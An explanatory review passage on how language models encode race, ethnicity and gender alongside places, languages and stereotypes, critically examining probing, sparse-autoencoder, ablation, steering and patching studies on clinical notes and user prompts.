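# How group labels, places, languages, cultures and stereotypes mix inside language models

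## How group information is stored in a language model and how researchers read it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next fragment of a text. It learns about ethnic groups from this text, which often mentions them by name or indirectly, rather than from a prepared list. Predicting the text well depends on patterns in who lives where, which languages go with which countries, and what people write about one another, fairly or unfairly. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied how systems of this kind store information about race, ethnicity, nationality and gender, and whether it can be separated from the stereotypes that accompany it.

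Suppose a doctor asks a model to suggest pain relief for a 42-year-old patient. The doctor's note may say that she is Mexican American. This is a direct cue, meaning text that states group membership. The note may instead contain an indirect cue, which suggests membership without stating it. Examples are her name, Guadalupe Hernández, a quotation from her in Chicano English (a dialect common among Mexican Americans), an address in Boyle Heights (a mostly Latino neighbourhood of Los Angeles), or a mention that she needed a Spanish interpreter. Hospital notes contain both kinds of cue. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) quotes "Pt is 42 yo AA female" (AA for African American) and "Pt required a Spanish interpreter" from a collection of clinical text.

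The model might connect these details through one internal marker for the group, which all five versions activate. It might instead store five unrelated sets of word associations. Or the label, the place and the language might use some of the same internal components, with a stereotype association among them. A stereotype association is a link between the group and a trait, job or behaviour that the model applies to individuals without evidence about them. We can't tell which of these possibilities is right from the suggested dose alone.

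### Tokens, layers and neurons

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector here is just a list of numbers, 768 of them in the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds to it:

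new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is a running total. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals). As the layers process "Spanish interpreter", attention can copy information from "Spanish" into the vector for "interpreter", and from there into the position where the model produces its recommendation. After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

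The feed-forward block breaks down further. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each v is an output vector that stays fixed after training. Each a is the neuron's activation, a number that depends on the current contents of the residual stream. A neuron with activation near zero adds almost nothing. In older models, the activation measures how well the stream matches one pattern. Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 use a gated design, in which the activation is the product of two such measurements and can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its vector. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 output vectors in all. Geva and colleagues found an output vector that favours the tokens "drinks", "coffee",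 "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

Many neurons respond to several themes that look unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Each concept then lies along a direction that involves many neurons, and these directions are nearly at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. Neurons with several themes can arise even when the model has enough neurons for each theme to have its own, and some concepts do not lie along a single direction. Still, most of the methods below look for directions.

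### Why labels pick up places, languages and stereotypes

Training rewards any regularity that makes the next token easier to predict. If articles about Boyle Heights often contain Spanish surnames, a model that raises the probability of Spanish surnames after "Boyle Heights" makes fewer errors. Words can also become associated without appearing next to each other. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector learned from the words around it. They note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what they find surprising. Counting these phrases would therefore make nursing look male. The embedding nonetheless places "nurse" closer to "woman", since it draws on all the contexts in which a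 word appears. Two words can also end up close together because they share an association. For example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", possibly because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations.

Some of these associations are accurate. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found harmless associations in embeddings (about flowers and insects), objectionable ones about race and gender, and others that matched the facts, such as the proportions of men and women with a given first name or career. A model learns all of these associations in the same way, and its training objective does not distinguish a population statistic from a slur. Bolukbasi and colleagues had to add the distinction themselves by separating words that are gendered by definition ("queen")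 from words that are not ("receptionist").

An association between a place and a group can be accurate and still mislead when a model applies it to one person. In a hypothetical neighbourhood, 90 of every 100 residents belong to a group, and 30 percent of that group need an interpreter. A model that infers the group from each resident's address and writes "interpreter required" will be wrong about at least 63 of every 100 residents, because 63 group members do not need one. The problem is worse when the association is false, as with the belief that patients from the group exaggerate pain.

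### Tools for reading and editing

Researchers most often look for group information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's internal activations. For *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 synthetic prompts in which a user states their gender, race and class in the first person. The prompts also mention somebody else with different traits ("my neighbor is rich"), so the probe has to identify the user's traits rather than any trait mentioned. The researchers added 500 prompts that disclose no traits, recorded the residual stream at the last token of every prompt, and fitted one classifier per trait at each layer. Each classifier's weights define a direction, and the probe's output is essentially the dot product of the residual stream with that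 direction.

A high probe score shows that the information is there and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues accept probes for auditing sensitive information and generating hypotheses, but not as proof that a model relies on what the probe finds. They also reject treating a probe's failure as proof that the model lacks a property, since a probe can miss properties that the model does encode. Researchers prefer linear classifiers for a similar reason. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats a warning by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema that a more complex probe may work out features that the network itself never uses.

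A logit lens scores an internal vector against the vocabulary as if it were the model's final state, then lists the tokens the vector most promotes. It works on a neuron's output vector or a probe's direction and quickly gives readable results, though these may be misleading. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look at the top 30 tokens for a sample of neurons and name any pattern that at least four tokens shared. In GPT-2, 37 percent of the tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55 and 23 percent, and every pattern the students found in the random vectors consisted of names. That may be because the model's vocabulary contains many names, but it is a problem for work on ethnicity, where researchers look for lists of surnames as evidence. The lens also misses indirect effects, such as when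 a vector activates neurons in later layers without promoting any informative tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the residual stream contains more than next-token predictions reveal.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to get past the problem of neurons that respond to a mix of themes. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. People, or another language model, then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which is 32 for every number in the activation vector.

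Their results are discouraging. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, both common and rare, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43 percent. On real activations, SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored nearly as high for interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30 percent of features recur when the same SAE is trained from a different random seed. The loss of rare features is a particular concern for group information, since small ethnic groups are rare in text. Another concern is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some texts because a narrower one activates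 in its place. A "Latino" feature might stay at zero on a text about Mexicans, and a researcher who checked only that feature would conclude that the model had not detected the cue.

None of these methods changes the model's computation, so none shows by itself how the information affects the output. In ablation, the researcher sets a neuron, feature or direction to zero and compares the outputs. If the suggested dose changes, that component was contributing to it, at least on those inputs. If the dose stays the same, the component may still contribute to it normally, because transformers often carry the same information in several places, and later components can make up for a missing one (the "hydra effect"). A change can also be hard to interpret, because zeroing a neuron that responds to five themes removes its response to all five.

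In steering, the researcher instead picks a vector, often the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the stream while the model runs. A consistent shift in the output is evidence that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model relies only or mainly on that direction. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, where a single direction can make a model more or less likely to decline requests without fully capturing how it represents refusal. If the strength is large enough, steering may also produce activations that no ordinary text would.

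### Three senses of "entanglement"

Papers on this subject often describe group labels and stereotypes as entangled, which can mean three things that need different evidence. Overlap means that one unit or direction responds to several kinds of content, such as a neuron that activates on both "Mexico" and "Spanish". Inference means that one cue activates the representation of another, as when "Spanish interpreter" moves the residual stream along the direction for "Hispanic". Dependence means that editing one representation changes the effect of the other on the output. For example, removing the label might increase or decrease the effect that mentioning an interpreter has on the dose the model recommends.

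Two concepts can share neurons without the model inferring one from the other. Superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, can make even unrelated concepts share them. A neuron may also respond to both "Mexico" and "Spanish" without either word activating the rest of what the model stores about the other. Even when the model does infer a group, that information may be present in the residual stream without affecting the answer.

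The effect of a stereotyped theme can also depend on a group label when the two are stored along directions at right angles. In a gated model, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings. If one reading picks up the label and the other picks up the theme, erasing the label sets the product to zero, so the theme no longer has any effect through that neuron. Comparing the two directions would not reveal this dependence.

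### An example in two dimensions

In a simplified example, the residual stream has only two numbers. The label direction, (1, 0), encodes that a text names a group, and the stereotype direction, (0.6, 0.8), encodes a stereotyped theme. Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap, with an angle of about 53 degrees between them.

A text that contains only the stereotyped theme, at strength 5, gives the state 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). A label probe takes the dot product of this state with (1, 0) and gets 3, although the text contains no label. Erasing the label direction sets the first number to zero and leaves (0, 4). This lowers the stereotype reading from 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 to 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, a loss of about a third. Likewise, if a text contains only the label, a stereotype probe gives a reading above zero, and erasing the stereotype direction removes about a third of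 the label signal.

| Text and edit | State | Label reading | Stereotype reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme only, strength 5 | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| Theme only, label direction erased | (0, 4) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Label only, strength 5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| Label only, stereotype direction erased | (3.2, −2.4) | 3.2 | 0 |

The 3 in the first row comes entirely from the part of the theme that points along the label direction; the model has not inferred the group. If the model did infer the group, and added 2 along the label direction as a result, the state would be (5, 4) and the probe would read 5. A researcher who sees only one reading, 3 or 5, cannot tell whether the model inferred the group. A better probe in this toy example points along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the stereotype direction. It reads 0 for (3, 4) and 1.6 for (5, 4). To get a similar probe in practice, the researcher would include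 texts with the theme but no label in the training set, marked as unlabelled.

Whether erasing the label changes the theme's effect depends on what the later layers read, which the table doesn't show. If they read along the stereotype direction, erasing the label cuts the effect from 5 to 3.2. If they read only the second number, the effect stays at 4. The overlap between the two directions is the same in both cases. Real streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and researchers have to estimate the directions from examples, which makes this harder to see.

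### Bias in word embeddings

The same problem came up earlier with word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the difference between "she" and "he" as a gender direction in an embedding built from Google News, and found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at one end and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" at the other. To remove the bias, they set the gender component to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition. Caliskan and colleagues then reproduced a range of human biases, known from psychological tests, in embeddings built from web text. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used a century of text to trace how stereotypes of women and ethnic groups in the United States had changed, some fading and others growing. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg tested the debiased embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They used a clustering algorithm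 to split the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias into two groups. The split matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words still guessed the gender association of 4,000 others correctly 88.9 percent of the time, down from 98.3 percent. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still included "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". This remaining association corresponds to the 4 left in (0, 4) in the two-dimensional example. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it, and that debiasing had mostly hidden the bias.

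## Neurons and features that respond to group labels, places, languages and slurs together

A transformer, unlike a word embedding, spreads its associations over thousands of neurons in every layer, and researchers can examine those neurons one at a time. To study race and ethnicity, Hu and colleagues looked for neurons that raise the probability of words about a group, checked what else the same neurons promote, and then altered them to see whether the models' guesses about hospital patients would change. They used Llama-3.1-8B (Meta, United States), Mistral-7B (Mistral AI, France) and Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba, China) because ideas about race vary between societies and models from different countries might reflect that.

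### The toxic statements and the hospital notes

The first set of texts, ToxiGen, is a large collection of toxic statements that a language model generated about minority groups. One example is the claim that Asians are using karate to take over the world. Hu and colleagues took about 9,900 annotated statements and grouped the relevant ones under four headings: Asian, Black, Latino and Native American. Statements like the karate example put the group label and the stereotype in the same sentence, so they don't train a probe to separate the two.

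The second set is *C-REACT* (Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,281 sentences from the discharge summaries of 12,000 patients in the critical care units of a Boston hospital. Four annotators without clinical training marked every phrase that might indicate race or ethnicity. They counted a mention as direct if it used a US census category ("AA female", "Latino") and as indirect if it gave a country, ancestry or language ("Pt speaks fluent Russian"). "Korean" is an indirect mention, since the census category is Asian. About 4,800 sentences contained at least one mention. Ten doctors then read the sentences and assigned each a race and an ethnicity, or neither. Where several doctors had read the same sentence, a majority vote settled disagreements.

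The dataset's race labels therefore record what doctors concluded from one sentence, which may differ from what the patient would have said. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee patients reported the information themselves. They also found that doctors had sometimes assigned a race to sentences about food, occupation, immigration status or war, which the researchers do not regard as evidence of race. When a note mentions only that the patient speaks Russian, the answer the dataset counts as correct, White, is itself an inference from language.

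Hu and colleagues used only the groups White, Black and Asian in the clinical tests because the data contained only three patients labelled Native American and none labelled Pacific Islander. They also left out the Latino category because C-REACT records it as an ethnicity, not a race.

### From a probe to a list of neurons

For each model, Hu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream after the final layer, averaged over all tokens in the text. The probe learns one direction, w, for each group. On ToxiGen, the probes classified 75 to 78 percent of test statements correctly among four groups.

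They then compared each direction with the output vector v of every neuron in the last four layers, using cosine similarity:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each direction, the researchers took the 20 neurons with the highest scores, used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens each neuron most promotes, and kept only the neurons whose tokens clearly matched the group.

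A ranking always produces a top 20, even when no neuron matches well. Hu and colleagues then read the tokens and removed candidates that looked irrelevant, so every remaining neuron was bound to look like it was about the group. The lists can show that such neurons exist, but not how much of the model's handling of race depends on them. Hu and colleagues might also have removed relevant neurons that promoted only stereotyped words, because without a group name they would have seemed unrelated.

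Another limit of the logit lens is that it shows what a neuron promotes when active, but not which texts activate it. Hu and colleagues measured activation separately on ToxiGen, and the two matched only partly. Neurons chosen for Latinos had a clearly positive average activation on statements about Latinos in Llama (0.83) and Qwen (0.71). Neurons chosen for Black people had positive averages on statements about Black people in Mistral and Llama, and weaker ones in Qwen. For Asians and Native Americans, the averages were often small and some were negative, so a neuron can raise the probability of "Chinese" without activating on a text about Asians.

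### What the neurons promote

The table gives some of the neurons that passed the filter, from both sets of texts.

| Model | Group the neuron was matched to | Some of the tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Asian | Li, Huang, Wang, Chen, Zhou |
| Llama | Black | Mississippi, Jamaica, Haiti, Harlem, Nigeria, Jazz |
| Llama | Black | tropical, jungle, mango, Congo, Caribbean |
| Qwen | Black | racist, racism, Harlem, segregation, interracial |
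| Qwen | Black | African, Afro, slave, slavery |
| Qwen | Latino | Spanish, Hispanic, Chile, Mexican, Guizhou (in Chinese) |
| Mistral | Native American | imperial, colonial, racist |

The first neuron's only theme is Chinese surnames. The second combines the American South, the Caribbean, West Africa and a kind of music, and its list also contains an old word for Black people that is now offensive. Mistral's neurons for Black people promote the same word. In Qwen, the lists with harmful content include references to slavery and segregation.

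The token lists support a narrower claim than Hu and colleagues' conclusion that harmful associations are built into all three models. "Racism", "Harlem" and "segregation" appear together in history books and newspapers, and a neuron that promotes all three helps to predict such text. None of these words attributes a trait to Black people, so the neuron does not encode a stereotype association as this report defines it. "Jungle" comes closer to a stereotype association, as do the Chinese words for "kung fu" and "laundry" in the lists for Qwen's neurons about Asian patients. But even these lists show only that the words share an output vector, and the model might never apply them to a particular patient.

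Some of the mixing comes from spelling. Llama's colonial neuron also promotes "Colonel", "Colin" and "colon", and one of its neurons for Black people promotes "blacklist" and "Blackburn". A Qwen neuron on the Asian list mostly promotes words for "habit", in English and Chinese. It is probably on the list because the Chinese character 习 appears both in the word for habit and in the surname of Xi Jinping, whose name is also among the neuron's tokens. Other mixtures have no obvious explanation, though superposition would produce pairs like them. Two of Qwen's neurons for Latinos promote "Guizhou", a province in south-western China, alongside "Spanish", and one Llama neuron promotes both "native" and "energy".

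The probe directions are harder to interpret than the neurons. Hu and colleagues single out only two of the 20 top tokens for Llama's Latino direction as relevant, "Mundo" (Spanish for "world") and "_BORDER", which looks like a name from computer code. None of the 20 tokens for Qwen's Black direction on ToxiGen has anything to do with Black people, and many are fragments of code. Yet the Qwen probe as a whole classified 75 percent of the statements correctly, so an unreadable token list is weak evidence that a direction carries no information.

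### Labels compared with countries and languages

On C-REACT, Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on direct and indirect mentions. The direct probes classified 90 to 94 percent of sentences correctly, and the indirect probes 76 to 82 percent. Their macro-F1 scores, which give small groups the same weight as large ones, were close, at 0.70 to 0.85 for direct mentions and 0.74 to 0.80 for indirect ones. Mistral's direct probe had 91 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.70, so it probably did badly on at least one of the smaller groups.

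The direct probes recovered general terms such as "Asian", "African" and "black", while the indirect probes recovered places. These were Haiti, the Caribbean and Nigeria for Black patients, and Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia for Asian patients. For White patients, many of the terms related to Russia, and Llama's indirect White direction promotes "Kremlin", "Putin" and "Moscow". Hu and colleagues trace this to the data, in which Russian is the most frequent language among the White patients. Data from a hospital with many Portuguese or Polish patients would presumably have produced a different "White" direction from the same model. The direction therefore reflects which languages were considered worth recording at this hospital, and is weak evidence of how Llama represents White people. The direct White probes were no more informative. Only Qwen's token list contained a word for "white", and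 the lists for the other two models were mostly fragments.

The direct and indirect lists share some neurons despite their different vocabulary. All three neurons on Llama's indirect list for Black patients are also on its direct list: the one with Mississippi and Jamaica, the one with "jungle", and one that promotes "African" and "Afro". The neuron for "China" and "Beijing" is on both of Llama's Asian lists. Llama's two lists for White patients share no neurons. The neuron from direct mentions promotes the word "white" in several languages, and the ones from indirect mentions promote Russian, Baltic and Central European names.

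The shared neurons are evidence that the representations overlap, but not that the model infers a group from a country or language. Testing for inference would require training a probe on sentences with group labels, then applying it to sentences that give only a country or a language. Hu and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of sentence. An indirect probe can therefore score 80 percent by telling Russian from Vietnamese and learning from the doctors' labels which one goes with "White".

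### Guessing race from a country or a language

Hu and colleagues also gave each model C-REACT sentences with only indirect cues and asked it to answer in words whether the patient in each was White, Black or African American, or Asian. Qwen made 36 errors, 27 of them White patients it classified as Asian. Mistral made 21 errors, 16 of them White patients it classified as Black. Llama made 413 errors and classified 395 of 537 White patients (74 percent) as Asian.

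Llama's result is odd because a probe on its residual stream separated the three groups of patients from indirect cues about 80 percent of the time, yet Llama's answers did not follow the doctors' labels. The probe had learned from those labels to associate Russian with White, but Llama had to make that link itself. Perhaps it placed Russia in Asia, where most of the country's land is, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

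To find the source of the errors, they examined the activations just before each model answered. They reported that the groups of neurons with consistently high activation often matched the direction of the errors. The table below shows some of their averages. "Label neurons" were found through direct mentions and "country neurons" through indirect mentions.

| Neurons | White patients, answered "White" | White patients, wrongly placed in the neurons' group | Patients from the neurons' group, answered correctly |
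|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Asian label neurons | +6.04 | +5.85 | +3.86 |
| Mistral, Black label neurons | +0.82 | +0.89 | −0.07 |
| Llama, Asian label neurons | −0.53 | −0.59 | −0.55 |
| Llama, Asian country neurons | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.47 |

Qwen tends to misclassify White patients as Asian, but the activation of its Asian label neurons can't explain why it gets some White patients right and others wrong. These neurons are very active, but they are just as active when Qwen classifies a White patient correctly, and less active when the patient is Asian. Mistral's Black label neurons have a slightly negative average activation on the Black patients it classified correctly. Qwen's country neurons for Black patients do respond mainly to Black patients. These two neurons, which promote African countries and the vocabulary of slavery, average +3.30 on Black patients whom Qwen classified correctly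 and between −0.78 and +0.40 on patients of other groups. But their highest average, +5.80, is for the four Black patients whom Qwen classified as White.

### Flipping the neurons

Hu and colleagues then changed the activations of the neurons tied to each model's most common error. They multiplied positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, rather than setting them to zero, so activations of 2 and −2 both became −10. Each of these neurons now subtracted its output vector from the residual stream, five times as strongly as it had added or subtracted it before. They also tested factors of 10 and 20.

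Flipping the label neurons with a factor of 5 corrected all the targeted errors in Qwen, about 80 percent in Llama and 75 percent in Mistral. None of the three models still gave its original wrong answer. Flipping the country neurons corrected far fewer errors and left some of the original answers in place. Larger factors gave worse results. At a factor of 20, Qwen gave no valid option in 63 percent of cases, and Mistral increasingly answered "Asian", which was also wrong. Invalid answers included "Russian", which was the cue, and "Yellow", an old racial term for Asians.

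Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons for explicit racial terms have a stronger causal effect on the answer than neurons for countries and languages. They suggest that several parts of the network carry an indirect cue, so other parts can compensate when one group of neurons is flipped. They also suggest that the label neurons are closer to where the network produces the label.

That last point may explain most of the result. The models had to answer with a word such as "Asian". Neurons in the last four layers affect the output almost directly, and Hu and colleagues had picked the label neurons because they promote words like "Asian". Making those neurons subtract instead lowers the score of that answer, whatever caused the error. A neuron that promotes "Mumbai" or "Vietnam" has much less effect on the scores of the three options.

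In Llama, for example, the Asian label neurons already had a negative average activation on the White patients it classified as Asian before the edit. On balance, they were lowering the probability of "Asian" while Llama answered "Asian". The edit made them lower it about five times as much, and most of the answers changed. These neurons can therefore override the error, but on average they did not produce it. Setting them to zero would have been a better test of their ordinary role and, going by the averages, might have made "Asian" more likely. Hu and colleagues also conclude that high activation was a poor guide to causal effect, because Llama's Asian country neurons were more active than its label neurons but had less effect when flipped.

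The comparison between the two kinds of neuron is also uneven. Mistral's list for Black patients has five label neurons, and its only country neuron is one of them, so flipping all five should have a larger effect than flipping the country neuron alone. Mistral and Qwen also made few errors to begin with, so Mistral's 75 percent comes from at most 21 sentences and Qwen's 100 percent from at most 36.

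A bigger gap is that Hu and colleagues report the effect of flipping neurons only for sentences the models had misclassified. If flipping the Asian neurons removes "Asian" from the answers, it corrects the answers for White patients whom Llama called Asian, but it also makes the answer wrong for every Asian patient the model had identified correctly. With one of three options gone, even a model that picked between the other two at random would be right half the time on the sentences it had wrongly labeled Asian. The experiment therefore shows that the answer to an indirect cue depends on a few late neurons in the limited sense that editing them can change it. It doesn't show that the edit made any model better at the task.

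### Earlier layers

Hu and colleagues searched only the last four layers, but an earlier experiment suggests that information about a patient's race enters the computation well before those layers. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write short descriptions of invented patients with a given disease.

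Without intervention, OLMo made the patient female in 98 percent of its descriptions of sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and 94 percent of those of multiple sclerosis, compared with about 64 and 76 percent of real patients in the United States. The researchers then ran the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the feed-forward output for the word "Male", and used it to replace the output for the last token of the disease's name. Copying the activation unchanged had little effect, but at double strength or more, replacing the output at a single middle layer, layer 18, made every patient male, and the text stayed fluent.

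The activation for "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer worked as well as the one for "Male". The researchers also patched it into sentences about jobs, such as one that begins "The nurse was fired because", and this changed the gender in 25 of the 26 sentences that OLMo had continued with a female pronoun. This is inference in this report's sense, because an indirect cue activated something that the model uses as gender, without any statement that someone was male. The effect may be smaller in ordinary text, because the patched activations were stronger than normal.

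OLMo made 69 percent of its sarcoidosis patients Black, while about 38 percent of American adults with the disease are Black. It made 74 percent of its hepatitis B patients Asian, while 21 percent of American adults with hepatitis B are Asian. Patches affected the patient's race at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer had much less effect than it had for gender. Patching eleven neighbouring layers at once worked best. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a search limited to the last four layers would have missed every layer where Ahsan and colleagues found an effect.

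They also used patching to give a race to patients whose notes did not state one. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. OLMo said yes more often with a patch taken from "The patient is Black" than with one taken from the White version. The gap averaged 8.25 percentage points over four wordings of the question, but varied widely between them (plus or minus 5.8 points). When they wrote the race into the prompt instead, the gap was 4.3 points in the same direction. A test on diagnosis found small but statistically significant differences in where the correct disease ranked on the model's list, though it used only one case for gender and one for race.

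### A feature for Black patients that also responds to prison and cocaine

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025), two of the same researchers, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The SAEs were ready-made, with about 16,000 features for a middle layer. The researchers ran discharge summaries through the models, took each feature's highest activation in each note, and trained a classifier to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or White. Only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race, so the classifier could rarely rely on the label.

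In both models the feature most predictive of race was one for African American ethnicity. When one Black and one White patient were picked at random, this feature alone had a higher value on the Black patient's note 63 percent of the time in the smaller model and 72 percent in the larger one, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

They then read the passages in the notes that activated the feature most. Many contained "Black" or "African American". Some described conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others were about incarceration, gunshot wounds, a fight with the police, and cocaine. A feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, responded to a similar mixture. These passages show what a feature responds to, so they are more direct evidence of overlap on the input side than Hu and colleagues' findings about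 which words a neuron promotes.

A model processes a note from left to right, so by the time it reaches "cocaine" it may already have processed the statement that the patient is Black. The feature might then be active because of the earlier words rather than "cocaine" itself. Running the same passages with the mention of race removed would show whether "cocaine" activates the feature without it.

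The choice of texts also affects what a feature seems to be about. An online catalogue described one Gemma feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the hospital notes it activated on replacements of heart valves and tubes. Ahsan and Wallace had another language model write new descriptions from clinical text before looking for features about race.

Next they raised the feature's activation while each model read 500 hospital summaries, and asked it to state each patient's race and say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. The smaller model now called every patient Black, and the larger one called 78 percent of them Black. Steering with features for White patients changed the share of "yes" answers far less (a fall of 1 point and a rise of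 9). None of the models' explanations for their answers mentioned race. In one example the smaller model went from "no" to "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication.

These are large effects, but two details weaken the conclusion that Gemma links Black patients with aggression. Ahsan and Wallace used a separate set of notes to choose the steering strength, with a score that rose with the number of "yes" answers and fell with garbled text, which favoured strengths that made patients look belligerent. More importantly, the feature responds to gunshots and arrests as well as to race, so raising it may add "violence" directly, without the model linking "Black" to "violent". Writing "African-American" into the same summaries and asking the same question would be a cleaner test, and the depression experiment in OLMo suggests that the effect might be smaller. The comparison with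 White patients is also inexact, because every candidate feature for "white" in the middle layer also responded to phrases like "white blood cell", and the researchers had to use features from later layers.

### Ablation in invented and in real cases

Ablating the feature worked fairly well on invented patients. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models for 500 descriptions of a patient with each of three conditions that strongly activate the feature, and counted how many were Black. They compared ablation with instructing the models to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes.

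| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With instruction | With feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation produced a lower share than the instruction every time. The study treats a lower share as better, even though gestational hypertension and fibroids are more common among Black women. It doesn't specify what the correct share would be.

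The harder tests used real hospital summaries, with "African-American" or its White counterpart written into otherwise identical text. The model had to say whether the patient was at risk of the condition, based on the patient's history. A fourth test, Q-Pain, describes patients in pain and asks whether to offer them medication, which they should always get. Ahsan and Wallace measured bias as the difference in the model's log-odds of answering "yes" over "no" between the Black and White versions. All the differences were statistically significant. For fibroids the gap was 0.51, so the odds of "yes" were about 1.7 times as high when the patient was Black. For cocaine the gap was 0.15, or about 1.16 times the odds. The smaller of the two models was more willing to offer pain medication to Black patients than to White patients, and the larger one was less willing.

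This time they ablated every race or ethnicity feature they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This barely changed the gap, which stayed the same in three of the five tests and shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. Ablating such features in five layers at once worked no better. The plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, and in the cocaine test it overcorrected and raised the odds of "yes" for White patients.

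Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is fairly concentrated in a simple prompt about one disease, but more spread out and mixed with clinical concepts in a real note. If so, an SAE user who wanted to remove the rest would have to decide whether each clinical feature also encoded race, and would risk removing medical information with it. But the failure could have other causes. By the middle layer, attention may already have copied "African-American" into the vectors of later words, in a form that none of the seven or nine features captures. The SAEs may also never have learned the relevant features, since most SAE designs missed nearly all the rare features in tests on artificial data.

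## Names, jobs and tastes that the model reads as identity

Hu and colleagues did not check whether a probe trained on stated labels also responds to indirect cues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this in a December 2025 preprint, but for the model's users rather than patients in notes. They trained probes on users' stated gender, race and class, then applied them to users who mention only a name, a job or a taste.

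### From stated traits to a name or a job

They used Magistral from Mistral AI (24 billion parameters), Qwen3 from Alibaba (14 billion), GPT-OSS from OpenAI (20 billion) and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit (1 billion). Each trait had two values: male or female, Black or White, rich or poor. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages so that the probes would not depend on English phrasing. They kept the layer where the probes worked best, which was layer 20 of 40 in Magistral.

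The main score is the AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On stated traits, the average AUC was at least 0.99 in the three larger models and 0.921 in OLMo. This test is easy because the text contains words like "I'm a woman".

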